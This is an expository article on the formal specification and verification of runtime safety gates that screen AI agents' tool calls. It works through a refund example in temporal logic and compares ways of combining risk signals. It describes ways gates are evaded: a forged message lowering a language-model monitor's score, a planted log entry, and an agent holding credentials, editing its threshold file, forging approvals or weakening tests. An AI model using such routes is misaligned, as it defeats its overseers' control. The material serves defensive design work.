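# Formal specification and verification of runtime safety gates for AI systems

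## What a runtime safety gate is and what can be proved about one

A runtime safety gate is a software component that decides, while an AI system is running, whether an action the system has proposed may take effect. Gates are often used with AI agents, systems in which a language model chooses which outside tools to call, such as a customer database or a payment service, and in what order. The gate sits between the model and the tools and controls which of the model's requests reach them, without changing the model itself. In the simplest gates, another program rates the proposed action for risk, and the gate allows the action only if the rating is within a set limit. Engineers can state such a rule exactly and prove that a gate follows it. That proof does not establish that the rating reflects the action's actual risk, or that the system cannot bypass the gate.

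### One refund, from request to payment

For example, an online shop might use an AI agent to answer customers. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and asks for the $48 back. The agent looks up the order and produces a structured request to refund $48 to the card used for the purchase. No money has moved yet. The request is a *proposed action*, which is what the AI system asks to do before the gate has decided.

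A classifier now reads the request and returns a *risk score*, a number from 0 to 1 that should be higher for more dangerous actions. The shop trained the classifier on past refunds that its staff had marked as proper or improper. The lamp refund scores 0.07. The score must be below a fixed *threshold*, which the shop has set at 0.20, so the gate *releases* the refund and the payment service sends the money.

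The next request is for a $900 refund on a camera, to a card other than the one that paid for it, and it scores 0.31. The gate may *refuse*, which stops the refund, or *refer*, which holds it until a person decides. The same applies to a score of exactly 0.20, because the rule requires a score below the threshold. The rule determines only what the gate may release, so choosing between refusing and referring requires a separate policy. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a gate for agents that load packaged skills. Until someone has verified a skill, that gate's default is to refer every irreversible call the agent makes while using it.

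Sometimes the classifier crashes or returns its score too late. A gate is *fail-closed* if it refuses or refers whenever a needed check is missing, late or broken. Programmers have to build this in deliberately, because otherwise the gate might treat a missing score as zero and approve the payment.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives a general definition of a gate. The gate takes the history of past actions, the proposed action and one or more scores, and returns a decision before the action becomes irreversible. It may also substitute another action, such as a smaller refund. The shop's gate is simpler, since it has only three possible decisions and keeps no record of earlier refunds.

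### Traces and the two meanings of safety

Proofs about gates are about *traces*, where a trace is the recorded sequence of events in one run of the system, such as a proposal, a score of 0.07, a release and a payment. A *formal specification* is a condition written in a language with exact meaning, so that each trace either satisfies or violates it. "No payment goes out on a refund that scored 0.20 or more" is nearly a formal specification, but it is still in English. *Verification* is a proof or exhaustive check that a described system satisfies its specification under stated assumptions. Many proofs are about an *abstract model*, a simplified mathematical description of the gate, and don't directly cover the code that the shop runs.

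In formal methods, the field that deals in such proofs, a *safety property* is a condition of the form "this never happens". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual test, which is that every trace that violates the property has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the shop has paid a refund that scored 0.31, nothing later in the trace can undo the violation. Some safety properties are *invariants*, conditions that hold in every state the system can reach, such as a water tank never holding less than a litre. Others involve time, such as the paper's example of a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens. A *liveness property* has the form "this eventually happens", as in "every proposed refund eventually gets a decision". No finite trace can violate that property, because the decision might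 still come.

The definition of a safety property does not refer to harm. Suppose a thief learns to write requests that score 0.05, and the shop pays every one. The shop loses money even though the safety property holds. If a fault in the gate instead lets through an honest customer's refund that scored 0.25, that violates the property but hurts nobody. In everyday speech a safe system is one that does no damage, so a reader who sees "provably safe" has to find out which meaning the writer intends. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, uses "safety property" more loosely, for any condition on an agent's plan that can be written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. That would include many conditions that the older definition counts as liveness.

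### Four claims about the refund gate

Someone who calls the shop's refund system "verified" could mean any of these:

- The gate obeys its written rule: it never releases a refund unless the score is below 0.20.
- Every refund passes the gate before money moves.
- The score separates harmful refunds from harmless ones at a known error rate.
- Harmful refunds do not happen, even when someone is trying to cause them.

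A proof can establish whether the gate obeys its rule. The proof must cover every input the gate might receive, including malformed scores and scores that never arrive, so a thousand successful test refunds cannot replace it. It treats the score only as a number, so it would still hold if the classifier returned random values.

Whether every refund goes through it depends on the system around the gate. Computer security has long used the term *complete mediation* for the requirement that no action can take effect without passing the gate. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, applies it to agents by placing the decision at each tool call, instead of giving the agent a broad credential at the start to use as it likes. If the shop's agent holds the password of the payment service, it can pay without the gate,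 and no inspection or proof of the gate's own code would reveal this. A proof or an audit of the surrounding system has to establish who holds which credentials and whether some other tool, such as one that issues store credit, gives money away in another form.

The gate can err by *false admission*, releasing a harmful action, or by *false refusal*, stopping a harmless one. Estimating how often it makes each error requires statistics. The shop needs a *calibration set* of labelled past cases, which it also uses to choose the threshold, and an assumption about how those cases relate to future ones. The usual assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that swapping new cases with calibration cases would not change their joint probability. This assumption fails if a new fraud scheme appears after the calibration cases were collected.

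Showing the absence of harm requires an argument about the world and about an adversary, and the results so far are reason for caution. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) reports a test on a research system that held a tool call for human review if a language-model monitor scored it 3 out of 10 or higher. When the testers inserted a forged message from the user, the mean score of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score was below the threshold. The gate could have compared the score with 3 correctly in all 30 runs and still let the action through in those 12. Harm can also build up from actions that are each acceptable. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a planted log entry and repeatedly restarts a service. The agent has permission for every restart, but the service stays down. Thirty small refunds to one customer, each scoring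 0.10, would pass the shop's gate in the same way.

Du and colleagues built a monitor to catch such accumulation. It intercepts every tool call and applies fixed rules, so it is designed for both obedience to the rule and complete mediation. On the hardest of their four test suites, where an automated attacker writes the attacks, the monitor cut the share of successful attacks from 38.7 to 16.5 per cent.

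With a proof of the rule, a sound audit and a measured error rate, the shop could claim that every refund that took effect scored below 0.20, and that harmful refunds like those in the calibration set score that low no more often than a stated rate. It could not yet say what happens when customers change their behaviour in response to the gate.

### Where gates come from

Checking programs while they run is an old practice, but the field of runtime verification took its name from a 2001 workshop. Leucker describes it as a lightweight technique that checks whether the current execution satisfies or violates a given property. A monitor does the checking and, in its simplest form, outputs yes or no. Leucker and Schallhart's *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* compares the technique with testing and with model checking, which exhaustively searches a system's possible behaviours. A monitor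 checks only the current run, so it needs no model of the whole system, but it can report nothing about runs that have not occurred. It can also trigger a response during the run, and a gate is a monitor whose verdict comes early enough to stop the event it is checking. Dantas and colleagues found that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules on language-model agents, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches of a task.

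The idea of wrapping a simple component around a complicated one comes from control engineering. Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" describes the Simplex architecture, which his doctoral student Crenshaw (2008) summarises as switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a fast sorting program that cannot be verified and a slow one that has been. The fast program runs in an arrangement that lets it reorder items but not add, alter or delete any, and a single pass checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha remarks that a human could take the fast program's place. His aviation example is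 the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a simpler controller, derived from the 747, can handle.

Shields apply the idea to formal specifications. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) starts with a traffic-light controller that is too complex to verify and a few properties that must always hold, such as the two roads never both having green. An algorithm constructs a small circuit, the shield, from those properties alone. The shield monitors the controller's output and corrects it when it would break a property, changing as little as possible. The shield can't halt the system, because a traffic light must show something at every moment. The shop's problem is easier because a refund can wait.

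Alshiekh and colleagues then put shields around reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Their shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from or overrides an unsafe choice. It must act while danger can still be avoided, just as a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge. The shield therefore needs a model of how the surroundings respond, and its guarantee holds only if that model includes everything the real surroundings can do. Later work keeps this arrangement; *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the learned controller as a black box.

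The threshold on a risk score comes instead from work on controlling access to secret documents. In 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, argued that fixed access rules were too rigid and that access decisions should take measured risk into account. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) turned this idea into a model in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*. They define the risk of an access as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage, and they set two boundaries on the risk scale. The system allows an access below the lower boundary, denies one above the upper boundary, and allows one in between with precautions, such as closer auditing or a deduction from the user's personal risk allowance.

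On that definition, a 2 per cent chance that a $900 refund is fraudulent is a risk of $18, while the same chance on the $48 lamp is a risk of 96 cents. A score that measures only the likelihood of fraud would be the same for both, so the shop should know whether its classifier estimates likelihood or risk. Cheng and colleagues write that assigning the probabilities is a guess, as is every access decision under any policy, but that their model at least makes the guess explicit. Du and colleagues, who revive the approach for AI agents, say it was little used in the intervening years, perhaps because conventional rules worked tolerably for human users. People act slowly and fear consequences, whereas agents act at machine speed without that fear.

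### Why the gate is within reach of proof

The shop cannot prove that its agent proposes only justified refunds. Customers can write anything to the agent, and a language model's parameters contain no explicit rule for when it will propose a refund. There is also no exact definition of "justified" to use in a proof. Bloem and colleagues point out that a complete specification of a complex design can be as hard to write as the design itself.

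The gate has neither difficulty. Its rule fits on one line, and it has few inputs. If the classifier reports scores to two decimal places, there are 101 possible scores, and a missing score makes 102 cases. The gate should release in the 20 cases from 0.00 to 0.19 and in none of the other 82, and a computer can check them all instantly. Real gates have more inputs and need more sophisticated methods, but the principle is the same. The proof also doesn't need to mention the agent. Bloem and colleagues build their shields to work with any design, so changing the design does not invalidate the shield. Likewise, the shop can replace its language model without redoing the proof about the gate.

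Even a small gate can fail because of something outside it. Sha says engineers must verify the simple component's logic and also that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt it, that it runs in time, and that it still works under the faults the designers have assumed. For example, an agent with write access to the file that stores the threshold could change it from 0.20 to 1, and the gate would still compare correctly, but against the wrong threshold.

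The refund gate also differs from Sha's sorting example in a way that no engineering of the gate can remove. A single pass over a list establishes that the list is in order, which is what the user wanted. The refund gate compares a classifier's output with 0.20, which establishes only that the output is small. The classifier is a learned program that this kind of proof can't cover, and the calculation doesn't include what the customer actually did with the lamp.

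## Writing the threshold as a formal condition

In English, the shop's rule was that no payment goes out on a refund that scored 0.20 or more. Suppose the classifier crashes, the gate receives no score, and the payment goes out anyway. The payment doesn't break the rule as worded, because the refund had no score, but the shop would surely want it to count as a violation. A formal version has to define whether each such case is a violation, and small differences in wording change the result.

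### "Only if" and "if and only if"

The simplest version covers a single decision. If *s* stands for the risk score, the gate may release the refund only if *s* is below 0.20:

`release → s < 0.20`

This is a *predicate*, a statement that becomes true or false once someone fills in the score and the decision. The arrow is an implication, which is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Releasing the camera refund, which scored 0.31, makes the predicate false. Refusing it makes the left side false, so the predicate is true.

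A gate that refuses everything therefore satisfies the condition. The condition limits what the gate may release and never obliges it to release anything. If the shop also wants to forbid needless refusals, it can write "if and only if":

`release ↔ s < 0.20`

Now refusing the lamp refund, which scored 0.07, is a violation too. Research on policy enforcement separates the same two demands. *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, calls an enforcer *sound* if every trace it produces complies with the policy, and *transparent* if it doesn't change traces that already complied. The gate that refuses everything is sound but not transparent.

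An "if and only if" rule can conflict with a second rule that the shop adds later, such as one requiring a manager's approval for refunds over $500. If an unapproved $600 refund scores 0.05, the first rule requires the gate to release it and the second forbids release. Two "only if" rules can't conflict like this, because each only restricts what the gate may release. Keeping "only if" for the safety condition is simpler, with a separate rule that the gate must release a refund that has passed every check the shop requires.

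### From one decision to a whole trace

The predicate covers one decision, but a formal specification has to be true or false of a trace. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express conditions on traces. It starts from *atomic propositions*, simple statements that are true or false at each step, such as "paid" (a payment happens at this step) and "low" (a score below 0.20 arrives at this step). A trace is then a sequence of sets, each containing the propositions that hold at that step. The trace for the lamp refund is `{proposed}, {low}, {paid}`.

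LTL combines propositions with the ordinary "not", "and" and "or" and with operators about time. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, explain the main ones informally:

- *next* φ: φ holds at the next step.
- φ *until* ψ: ψ holds at some step, and φ holds at every step before it.
- *eventually* φ (written ◇ or F): φ holds at some step.
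- *always* φ (written □ or G): φ holds at every step.

A first attempt at the refund rule is `always (paid → low)`. It fails on the lamp refund, because the low score arrives one step before the payment and the formula wants both at the same step. The shop could copy the score into the payment record. It could also use an operator that looks backwards, *once* (written ◆), which means "now or at some earlier step":

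`always (paid → once low)`

"Always" applies the rule to every step of the trace, the arrow limits it to steps where money moves, and "once" requires the score to appear somewhere in the history.

The formula refers to payments, not requests for payment, and the difference matters. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes a monitor that checks the formula "always, no unapproved request". When an agent makes an unapproved request, the gate blocks it, but the request has still happened, so the formula stays violated for the rest of the trace. If the gate blocks whenever the monitor reports a violation, it will reject every later request, including harmless ones. A formula about completed payments avoids this, and the shop can keep a separate log of attempts.

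LTL is usually defined over infinite traces, but a log is finite. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) uses LTLf, a version for finite traces. The choice makes little difference to the refund rule, but it matters for "every proposed refund eventually gets a decision". If the log closes at midnight with one refund still waiting, it violates this rule under LTLf, even though the decision may come a minute later.

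The formula still has a serious fault. If the lamp refund scores 0.07 and the shop then pays the camera refund, a payment has followed a low score and the formula is satisfied. The propositions don't record which refund the score belongs to. First-order logic fixes this by letting events carry data and letting formulas quantify over it:

`always, for every refund r: paid(r) → once (there is a score s such that scored(r, s) and s < 0.20)`

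### Four cases that loose wording leaves open

In the trace `scored(41, 0.20), paid(41)`, the score is exactly at the threshold. "Refuse refunds above 0.20" permits this payment and "release only below 0.20" forbids it. Either rule is defensible, but the shop's policy, code and error estimates must all use the same one. Under the second rule, if the classifier returns 0.1996 and the log rounds it to 0.20, a correct release looks like a violation, so the specification should state whether it refers to the returned score or the logged one. Computers also store most decimal fractions inexactly. In the common 32-bit format, 0.70 becomes about 0.69999999, which is less than the 64-bit version of 0.70, so a score of exactly 0.70 could pass a rule that releases only below 0.70. With 0.20 the error goes the other way. The shop can avoid this problem by storing scores as whole hundredths.

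**A missing or late score.** In the trace `proposed(42), paid(42), scored(42, 0.31)`, the score arrives after the payment. A gate programmed to refuse at 0.20 or more had no score to compare when it decided, and it let the refund through. The payment violates the formula with "once" because no earlier step contains a score for refund 42, and it would do so even if the late score were 0.05. Ferrando calls a system fail-open if it permits an operation without a usable verdict from a mandatory check, and points out that a late verdict can support a later reaction but can't prevent the operation. With the "only if" wording, the shop doesn't need a separate rule that the gate must be fail-closed, because paying without a score already breaks the condition.

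Computer arithmetic includes a special value called NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as dividing zero by zero. Every size comparison involving NaN is false. A gate that refuses a refund if the score is at least 0.20, and otherwise releases it, therefore allows the trace `scored(43, NaN), paid(43)`. A gate that releases a refund only if the score is below 0.20 doesn't allow this trace, because that comparison is also false. The two gates behave identically for ordinary numbers, so tests that use only ordinary numbers can't reveal the difference.

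The second wording doesn't exclude every invalid number. Some programs return −1 to signal an error, and −1 is below 0.20. The condition should therefore require a score of at least 0 and less than 0.20.

**A score for an earlier version of the action.** Here the agent changes the request after the classifier has scored it:

`proposed(44, $48, original card), scored(44, 0.07), changed(44, $480, new card), paid(44, $480, new card)`

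Refund 44 did receive a low score, so a formula that identifies refunds only by number is satisfied. The score has to be tied to the content that the classifier read. With *a* for the amount and *c* for the card, the condition becomes:

`always, for every r, a, c: paid(r, a, c) → once (there is an s such that scored(r, a, c, s) and 0 ≤ s < 0.20)`

Ferrando states the general requirement behind this repair. Let *b* be the correct answer for a history and *obs* what the monitor sees of that history. The monitor's view is sufficient if any two histories that look the same to it also have the same correct answer:

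`obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)`

If a log records only the refund number and the score, the altered refund looks exactly like an honest one. A monitor that uses only that log cannot block the altered refund without also blocking the honest one.

Even a score for the right amount and card can go out of date. For example, the customer might get the money back through the telephone helpline while the request is waiting, and nothing in the request would change. Limiting the age of the score reduces this risk, but expressing that limit requires a logic that can measure time.

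### Adding a time limit

Suppose the shop requires a person to have approved this same refund within the last ten minutes. LTL can put events in order but can't measure the time between them. Metric first-order temporal logic, or MFOTL, adds timestamps to the trace and time intervals to the operators, and it keeps the data that events carry. Hublet and colleagues illustrate it with two rules from data protection. Under the first, a system may use a person's data only if that person has previously consented to the use or the operator has claimed another legal ground. Under the second, the system must delete a person's data within 30 days of that person's request.

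The refund rule resembles the consent rule, with a time limit added. If timestamps count seconds, it reads:

`always, for every r, a, c: paid(r, a, c) → once[0,600] (there is a person p such that approved(p, r, a, c))`

The interval means the approval must be between 0 and 600 seconds old. If a manager approves the $48 refund at 14:02:00, a payment at 14:11:00 satisfies the rule, because 540 seconds have passed, and a payment at 14:13:00 violates it. Approval of $48 doesn't cover a payment of $480, because the variables *r*, *a* and *c* must have the same values in both events.

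The unit of time matters because MFOTL's timestamps are whole numbers. If the shop counted in whole minutes and wrote an interval from 0 to 10, an approval at 14:02:00 would still cover a payment at 14:12:59, almost eleven minutes later. Limits that count events depend instead on which events reach the monitor. Ferrando gives the example of a monitor that requires approval within the last six observations. If someone later filters routine diagnostic messages out of the monitor's input, the same approval appears more recent.

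A manager might also withdraw an approval before the payment. "Once" would still be true because of the old approval, so the shop needs the operator *since*. The formula φ since[0,600] ψ is true now if ψ held at some moment in the last 600 seconds and φ has held at every step after that moment, including the present one. The stricter rule is then "No one has withdrawn approval, since someone approved." The same operator handles repeated scoring. If an agent submits the same refund twice and the classifier returns 0.31 and then 0.15, the 0.15 satisfies "once". To block the refund after any high score, even if a lower one follows, the shop has to add the condition that no score of 0.20 or more has ever occurred for that request.

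The refund rules depend only on past events, so the gate can evaluate them when it has to decide. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, study rules of the form "always φ" in which the truth of φ never depends on later events, because an enforcer must react immediately. The 30-day deletion rule doesn't have that form, and it needs an enforcer that can take actions itself.

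Checking a formula against a trace also doesn't establish that the events in the trace are genuine. If the agent can write "approved" into the log, it can satisfy the rule without a manager's approval. Ferrando argues that a language model's statement that an action has approval isn't evidence of the approval. The approval event has to come from a component that checked the manager's identity.

### Treating the score as an outside fact

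The formulas so far don't mention how the classifier computes its score; the event `scored(44, 0.07)` simply appears in the trace. The refund gate can observe a risk score but can neither cause nor prevent one. The same is true of knocks in an example by Hublet and colleagues, where an enforcer can close doors or keep them closed while people knock on them.

Macharski proposes this treatment for access control in company networks. Deep learning models are opaque and open to attack, which makes verifying them by traditional means computationally intractable. The proposed monitor therefore takes their risk signals as "opaque environmental facts" and evaluates MFOTL rules over them. Macharski states that a proof about such a monitor assumes the signals are genuine, an assumption that fails if an attacker deceives the classifier or corrupts its training.

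The shop could write a formula about the thing it cares about:

`always, for every r: paid(r) → not fraudulent(r)`

This is a good formula, but the gate can't evaluate it when it has to decide, because the trace doesn't yet contain an event that establishes whether the refund is fraudulent. A notice from the bank may establish this weeks later, or may never come. The threshold condition replaces "fraudulent" with something the gate can observe.

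### Measuring how far a trace is from violation

So far, a trace either satisfies the condition or violates it. Refunds that scored 0.19 and 0.02 both pass, but the shop may want to know that the first nearly failed. *Quantitative semantics* give each formula a number, often called its robustness, which is positive if the trace satisfies the formula with room to spare and negative if it violates the formula.

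*Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) defines such numbers for formulas about quantities that vary over time. The value of "*x* < *y*" is *y* − *x*. "Not" reverses the sign, "or" takes the larger of two values, and "and" therefore takes the smaller. "There is" takes the highest value that any choice can reach or approach, and "for every" takes the lowest. For the condition *s* < 0.20, the lamp refund has the value 0.20 − 0.07 = 0.13 and the camera refund has −0.11. If the shop pays three refunds that scored 0.07, 0.12 and 0.19, the value over all three is the lowest of their values, 0.01.

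The worked example is a signal that must settle after a disturbance. Within 10 time units, it must enter a band extending 0.5 above and below some level, then stay there for 8 units. In one trace, the 8-unit stretch with the least variation ranges from 1.75 to 3.0. The best level is the midpoint, 2.375, from which the signal differs by up to 0.625, so the value is 0.5 − 0.625 = −0.125. Its magnitude, 0.125, is also the smallest correction that would repair the trace. Lowering the peak and raising the low points by that amount would fit the signal into the band.

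The number can't show whether a condition holds exactly at the threshold. At a score of 0.20, *s* < 0.20 is false and "not *s* < 0.20" is true, but both have the value 0 because negation only reverses the sign. The gate has to use the true-or-false definition there. Rules that mix units cause another problem. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the amount is below $500 or the score is below 0.20. For a $48 refund that scored 0.31, the two values are 452 and −0.11, and "or" takes the larger value, 452, even though an amount in dollars can't be compared with a margin in score. Chalupa and colleagues suggest first scaling every quantity by its known range.

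The margin also measures distance only on the classifier's own scale. It does not show how easily an attacker could produce a large margin, for instance with a forged message like the one in *Trust Is Not a Score*.

### Translating rules from plain language

Few shop managers can write MFOTL, but a language model could translate their rules into it. Dantas and colleagues regard this step as the field's bottleneck. In their review, they report that only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations on one benchmark preserved the meaning of the original text. A checker using a wrong formula can report no violation in an unsafe plan.

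Those figures come from Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*. They gave language models descriptions of planning problems, such as stacking blocks into towers, and asked them to write the problems in PDDL, a formal language that planning programs read. Their algorithm turned each answer and the correct version into graphs and tested whether the two matched. Of GPT-4o's answers, 96.1 per cent were valid PDDL and 94.4 per cent described a problem that a planner could solve, but only 24.8 per cent described the right problem. The 34.2 per cent figure is for the most accurate model in the study, Gemma 2 27B, after extra training on the task.

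The results apply only loosely to the refund rule, because a PDDL problem describes a starting position and a goal, whereas a safety rule describes what must never happen. Some of the errors also came from the models repeatedly adding type labels, which are common in published PDDL but weren't used in these problems. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored the labels.

Tests on temporal logic are more relevant, but their results differ. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialised translator whose formulas were well-formed in 93.7 per cent of cases and equivalent to the intended formula in 27.8 per cent. Older general-purpose models scored between 7.1 and 15.4 per cent on equivalence. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) found much better results with six newer models. They took 15 requirements from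 real software documents, had each model translate each one five times, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. Single-attempt success rates ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. The newer models probably account for part of the gap, but 15 requirements are a small sample, and a human judge can accept any reasonable reading of an ambiguous sentence.

One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements had almost the same form as the refund rule, and the models got it right only 17 per cent of the time. It permitted a manual override except under two conditions. The models tended to write that the override is permitted if neither condition holds, which leaves out the case where one does. For the shop, the same mistake turns "refunds are allowed except when the score is 0.20 or more" into `always (low → eventually paid)`. A trace in which the shop pays the $900 camera refund satisfies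 that formula. Of the 450 formulas, 23 could be true when the system broke the requirement, and 32 left out part of the requirement.

Restricting the translator removes some errors. Schön and colleagues have a small model answer multiple-choice questions about the instruction, such as whether it names a place to avoid, and a fixed program assembles the formula from the answers. This guarantees that every formula is well-formed, but not that it is the intended one, so they test for that.

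### Checking a translation with example traces

Reading the formula is an unreliable check, even for people who know the notation. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) found several recurring misconceptions about LTL among researchers and learners, using three written surveys and a round of interviews. Participants translated in both directions between formulas and English, and judged whether particular traces satisfied a formula. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain its formula in a paragraph or two, but the explanation may repeat a mistake in the formula because the same model wrote both. They also recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines. The *nl2spec* (2023) system shows which fragment of the sentence produced which part of the formula, so that the user can correct one part at a time.

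A reviewer who knows the business but not the logic can still say whether a given trace should be allowed. A program then evaluates the formula on that trace, and the reviewer compares the two answers. Three candidate versions of the refund rule show how this works:

- A: the shop pays a refund only after a valid score below 0.20.
- B: the shop never pays a refund that scored 0.20 or more.
- C: if a refund scores below 0.20, the shop eventually pays it.

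| Complete trace | Should the rule allow it? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| score 0.07, paid | yes | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| score 0.31, paid | no | violated | violated | satisfied |
| no score, paid | no | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| score 0.07, refused | yes | satisfied | satisfied | violated |

The candidates all give the same result for the ordinary case in the first row. The second and fourth rows eliminate C, and only the missing score distinguishes A from B.

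A list of examples can't prove that a formula is right. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) notes that a set of allowed and forbidden traces usually specifies the intended behaviour only in part, so several formulas may fit all of them. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* addresses this by having the computer search for traces on which the remaining candidates disagree and ask the user about them. For the refund rule, one such trace is a request that scores 0.31, then 0.15 on a second attempt, and is followed by a payment. A allows the payment and B forbids it, and the shop's original sentence doesn't specify whether a second attempt should count.

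## Combining scores, checks and approvals into one decision

So far the refund gate has compared one risk score with one threshold. The shop can also check whether the money would go back to the card used to pay, whether the customer has already had a refund on the same order, and whether a manager has approved the request. The gate has to return one decision, so the shop needs a rule for combining these results with the score. It could add them all up and compare the total with a threshold, or make each one a mandatory check that can stop the refund by itself.

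### How a sum can outvote a certain signal

A *weighted sum* multiplies each risk signal by a weight that reflects its importance and adds the results. With three signals *m*, each between 0 and 1, three weights *w* and a threshold τ, the rule is:

`release only if w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ < τ`

A *conjunction* is a list of conditions joined by "and":

`release only if check₁ passes and check₂ passes and check₃ passes`

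In a conjunction, a check that fails or returns no result stops the action, regardless of the other checks' results. Conjunctions are therefore non-compensatory, unlike weighted sums, which decision researchers call *compensatory* because a good value on one attribute can make up for a bad value on another.

*Trust Is Not a Score* takes its example of a weighted sum from a software vendor's introductory documentation. The vendor's rule quarantines a message when the weighted sum of three probabilities reaches 0.6, and the weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. A single signal can add at most 0.45, so no signal can quarantine a message on its own, and the two lighter signals together reach only 0.55. A message that is 85 per cent likely to be a request for login details scores 0.38, which is below even the lower band that the vendor reserves for human review. Another of the vendor's guides gives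 each hazard its own threshold, so the company uses both designs.

Suppose the shop copied these numbers, with 0.45 for the classifier's risk score, 0.30 for a card other than the one that paid, and 0.25 for a repeat refund on the same order. The $900 camera refund scored 0.31 and would go to a different card, but it isn't a repeat:

`0.45 × 0.31 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.44`

The gate releases it, though the original rule, which used only the classifier's score, would have stopped it. By taking account of another warning sign, the shop has weakened its gate.

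Some systems also let reassuring signals subtract from the total. grith's *Composite scoring* documentation describes a product that screens actions such as web requests by adding up the scores of all the filters that matched. The product allows actions that score 3.0 or below, queues those above 3.0 and up to 8.0, and denies those above 8.0. Three of the filters each subtract 1.0 when they recognise something known to be good. If an action's other filters add up to 4.5, two of these deductions lower its score to 2.5, so it is allowed instead of queued.

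### When the two rules agree

Lowering the threshold makes a weighted sum stricter, and *Trust Is Not a Score* proves how low it must be to match a conjunction. The result has three assumptions:

- All the weights and the threshold are positive.
- Every signal is either 0 or 1, and both rules use the same signals, so the conjunction refuses a case exactly when at least one signal is 1.
- For each signal, the set of cases includes one in which only that signal is 1.

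The two rules then make the same decision on every case if and only if the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight:

`0 < τ ≤ min(w₁, …, wₙ)`

To prove this, first suppose the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight. A case with no signals has a sum of 0, which is below the threshold, so both rules release it. A case with at least one signal has a sum of at least the smallest weight, so both rules refuse it. Now suppose the threshold is greater than some weight *w*ⱼ. By the third assumption, there is a case in which only signal *j* is 1. Its sum is *w*ⱼ, which is below the threshold, so the weighted sum releases it and the conjunction refuses it.

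With the vendor's weights, the rules agree for thresholds up to 0.25, far below the published 0.6. At 0.25, any one signal is enough to refuse, so the weights no longer affect the decision and the sum is equivalent to a conjunction.

The third assumption matters because signals might always occur together. If every suspicious case had at least two signals, the smallest sum for such a case would be 0.55, and any positive threshold up to 0.55 would also match the conjunction.

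The result doesn't cover continuous scores. To use them in a conjunction, the shop would have to give each one a cut-off, for example failing the check at 0.5 or more. If the signal with the smallest weight is 0.5 and the other two are 0, the weighted sum is 0.125, so refusing that case requires a threshold of at most 0.125. If all three signals are 0.49, every check passes but the sum is 0.49, so releasing that case requires a threshold above 0.49. No threshold satisfies both requirements.

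The result also provides little information about noise. When a binary detector misses a fault or raises a false alarm, both rules receive the same wrong input and still agree, but the result does not estimate how often such errors occur. With continuous scores, a small fluctuation from 0.49 to 0.51 can change the outcome of a check while hardly changing the sum.

Taking the highest score is a simple way to combine several continuous scores into one without letting low scores offset high ones. The highest score is below 0.20 exactly when every score is below 0.20. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a design for controlling generative AI systems, combines detectors for the same kind of risk this way.

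A weighted sum can guarantee that a failed requirement blocks an action if the threshold for acting is high enough. For example, if three favourable signals have a maximum of 1 each and the system acts only when their total reaches 2.5, an action that scores 0 on one of them can reach only 2. Lavi (2026) argues in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems* that no choice of weights can guarantee this unless the system becomes an explicit set of hard constraints, but the proof assumes a case in which one requirement fails and the other signals still reach the threshold.

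That counterexample comes from *One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026), which studies gates for permissions, budgets and data quality. An earlier draft made a similar over-general claim, which Besanson withdrew after an independent reviewer refuted it. Under the corrected condition, other signals can offset a failed check exactly when the threshold is no greater than the sum of all the weights minus the smallest one. The argument is that if one check scores 0, the total can't exceed the sum of the other weights. Besanson marks the general proof as awaiting human review, although a computer has checked a set of cases with three gates. *Trust Is Not a Score* gives the corresponding result for risk signals instead of favourable ones. A high threshold can also block actions that fail no check. At 2.5, for example, the system refuses an action that scores 0.8 on all three signals, because its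 total is only 2.4.

### Tests on constructed faults

*Trust Is Not a Score* compares the rules on file changes that a coding agent proposes. Three detectors look for changes outside the permitted files, for passwords and other secrets, and for attempts to weaken the software's tests. Of the 174 constructed cases, 87 introduce a fault, each by a different method, and the other 87 are similar but harmless. A correct gate would block 63 of the faults and send the other 24 to a person.

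The study applies four rules: the conjunction, the weighted sum with the vendor's numbers, the weighted sum with the best numbers chosen in hindsight, and a simple check of the declared file path and the format of the change. In the first run, the detectors missed seven ways of silencing tests. The author improved the detectors and reran the same cases.

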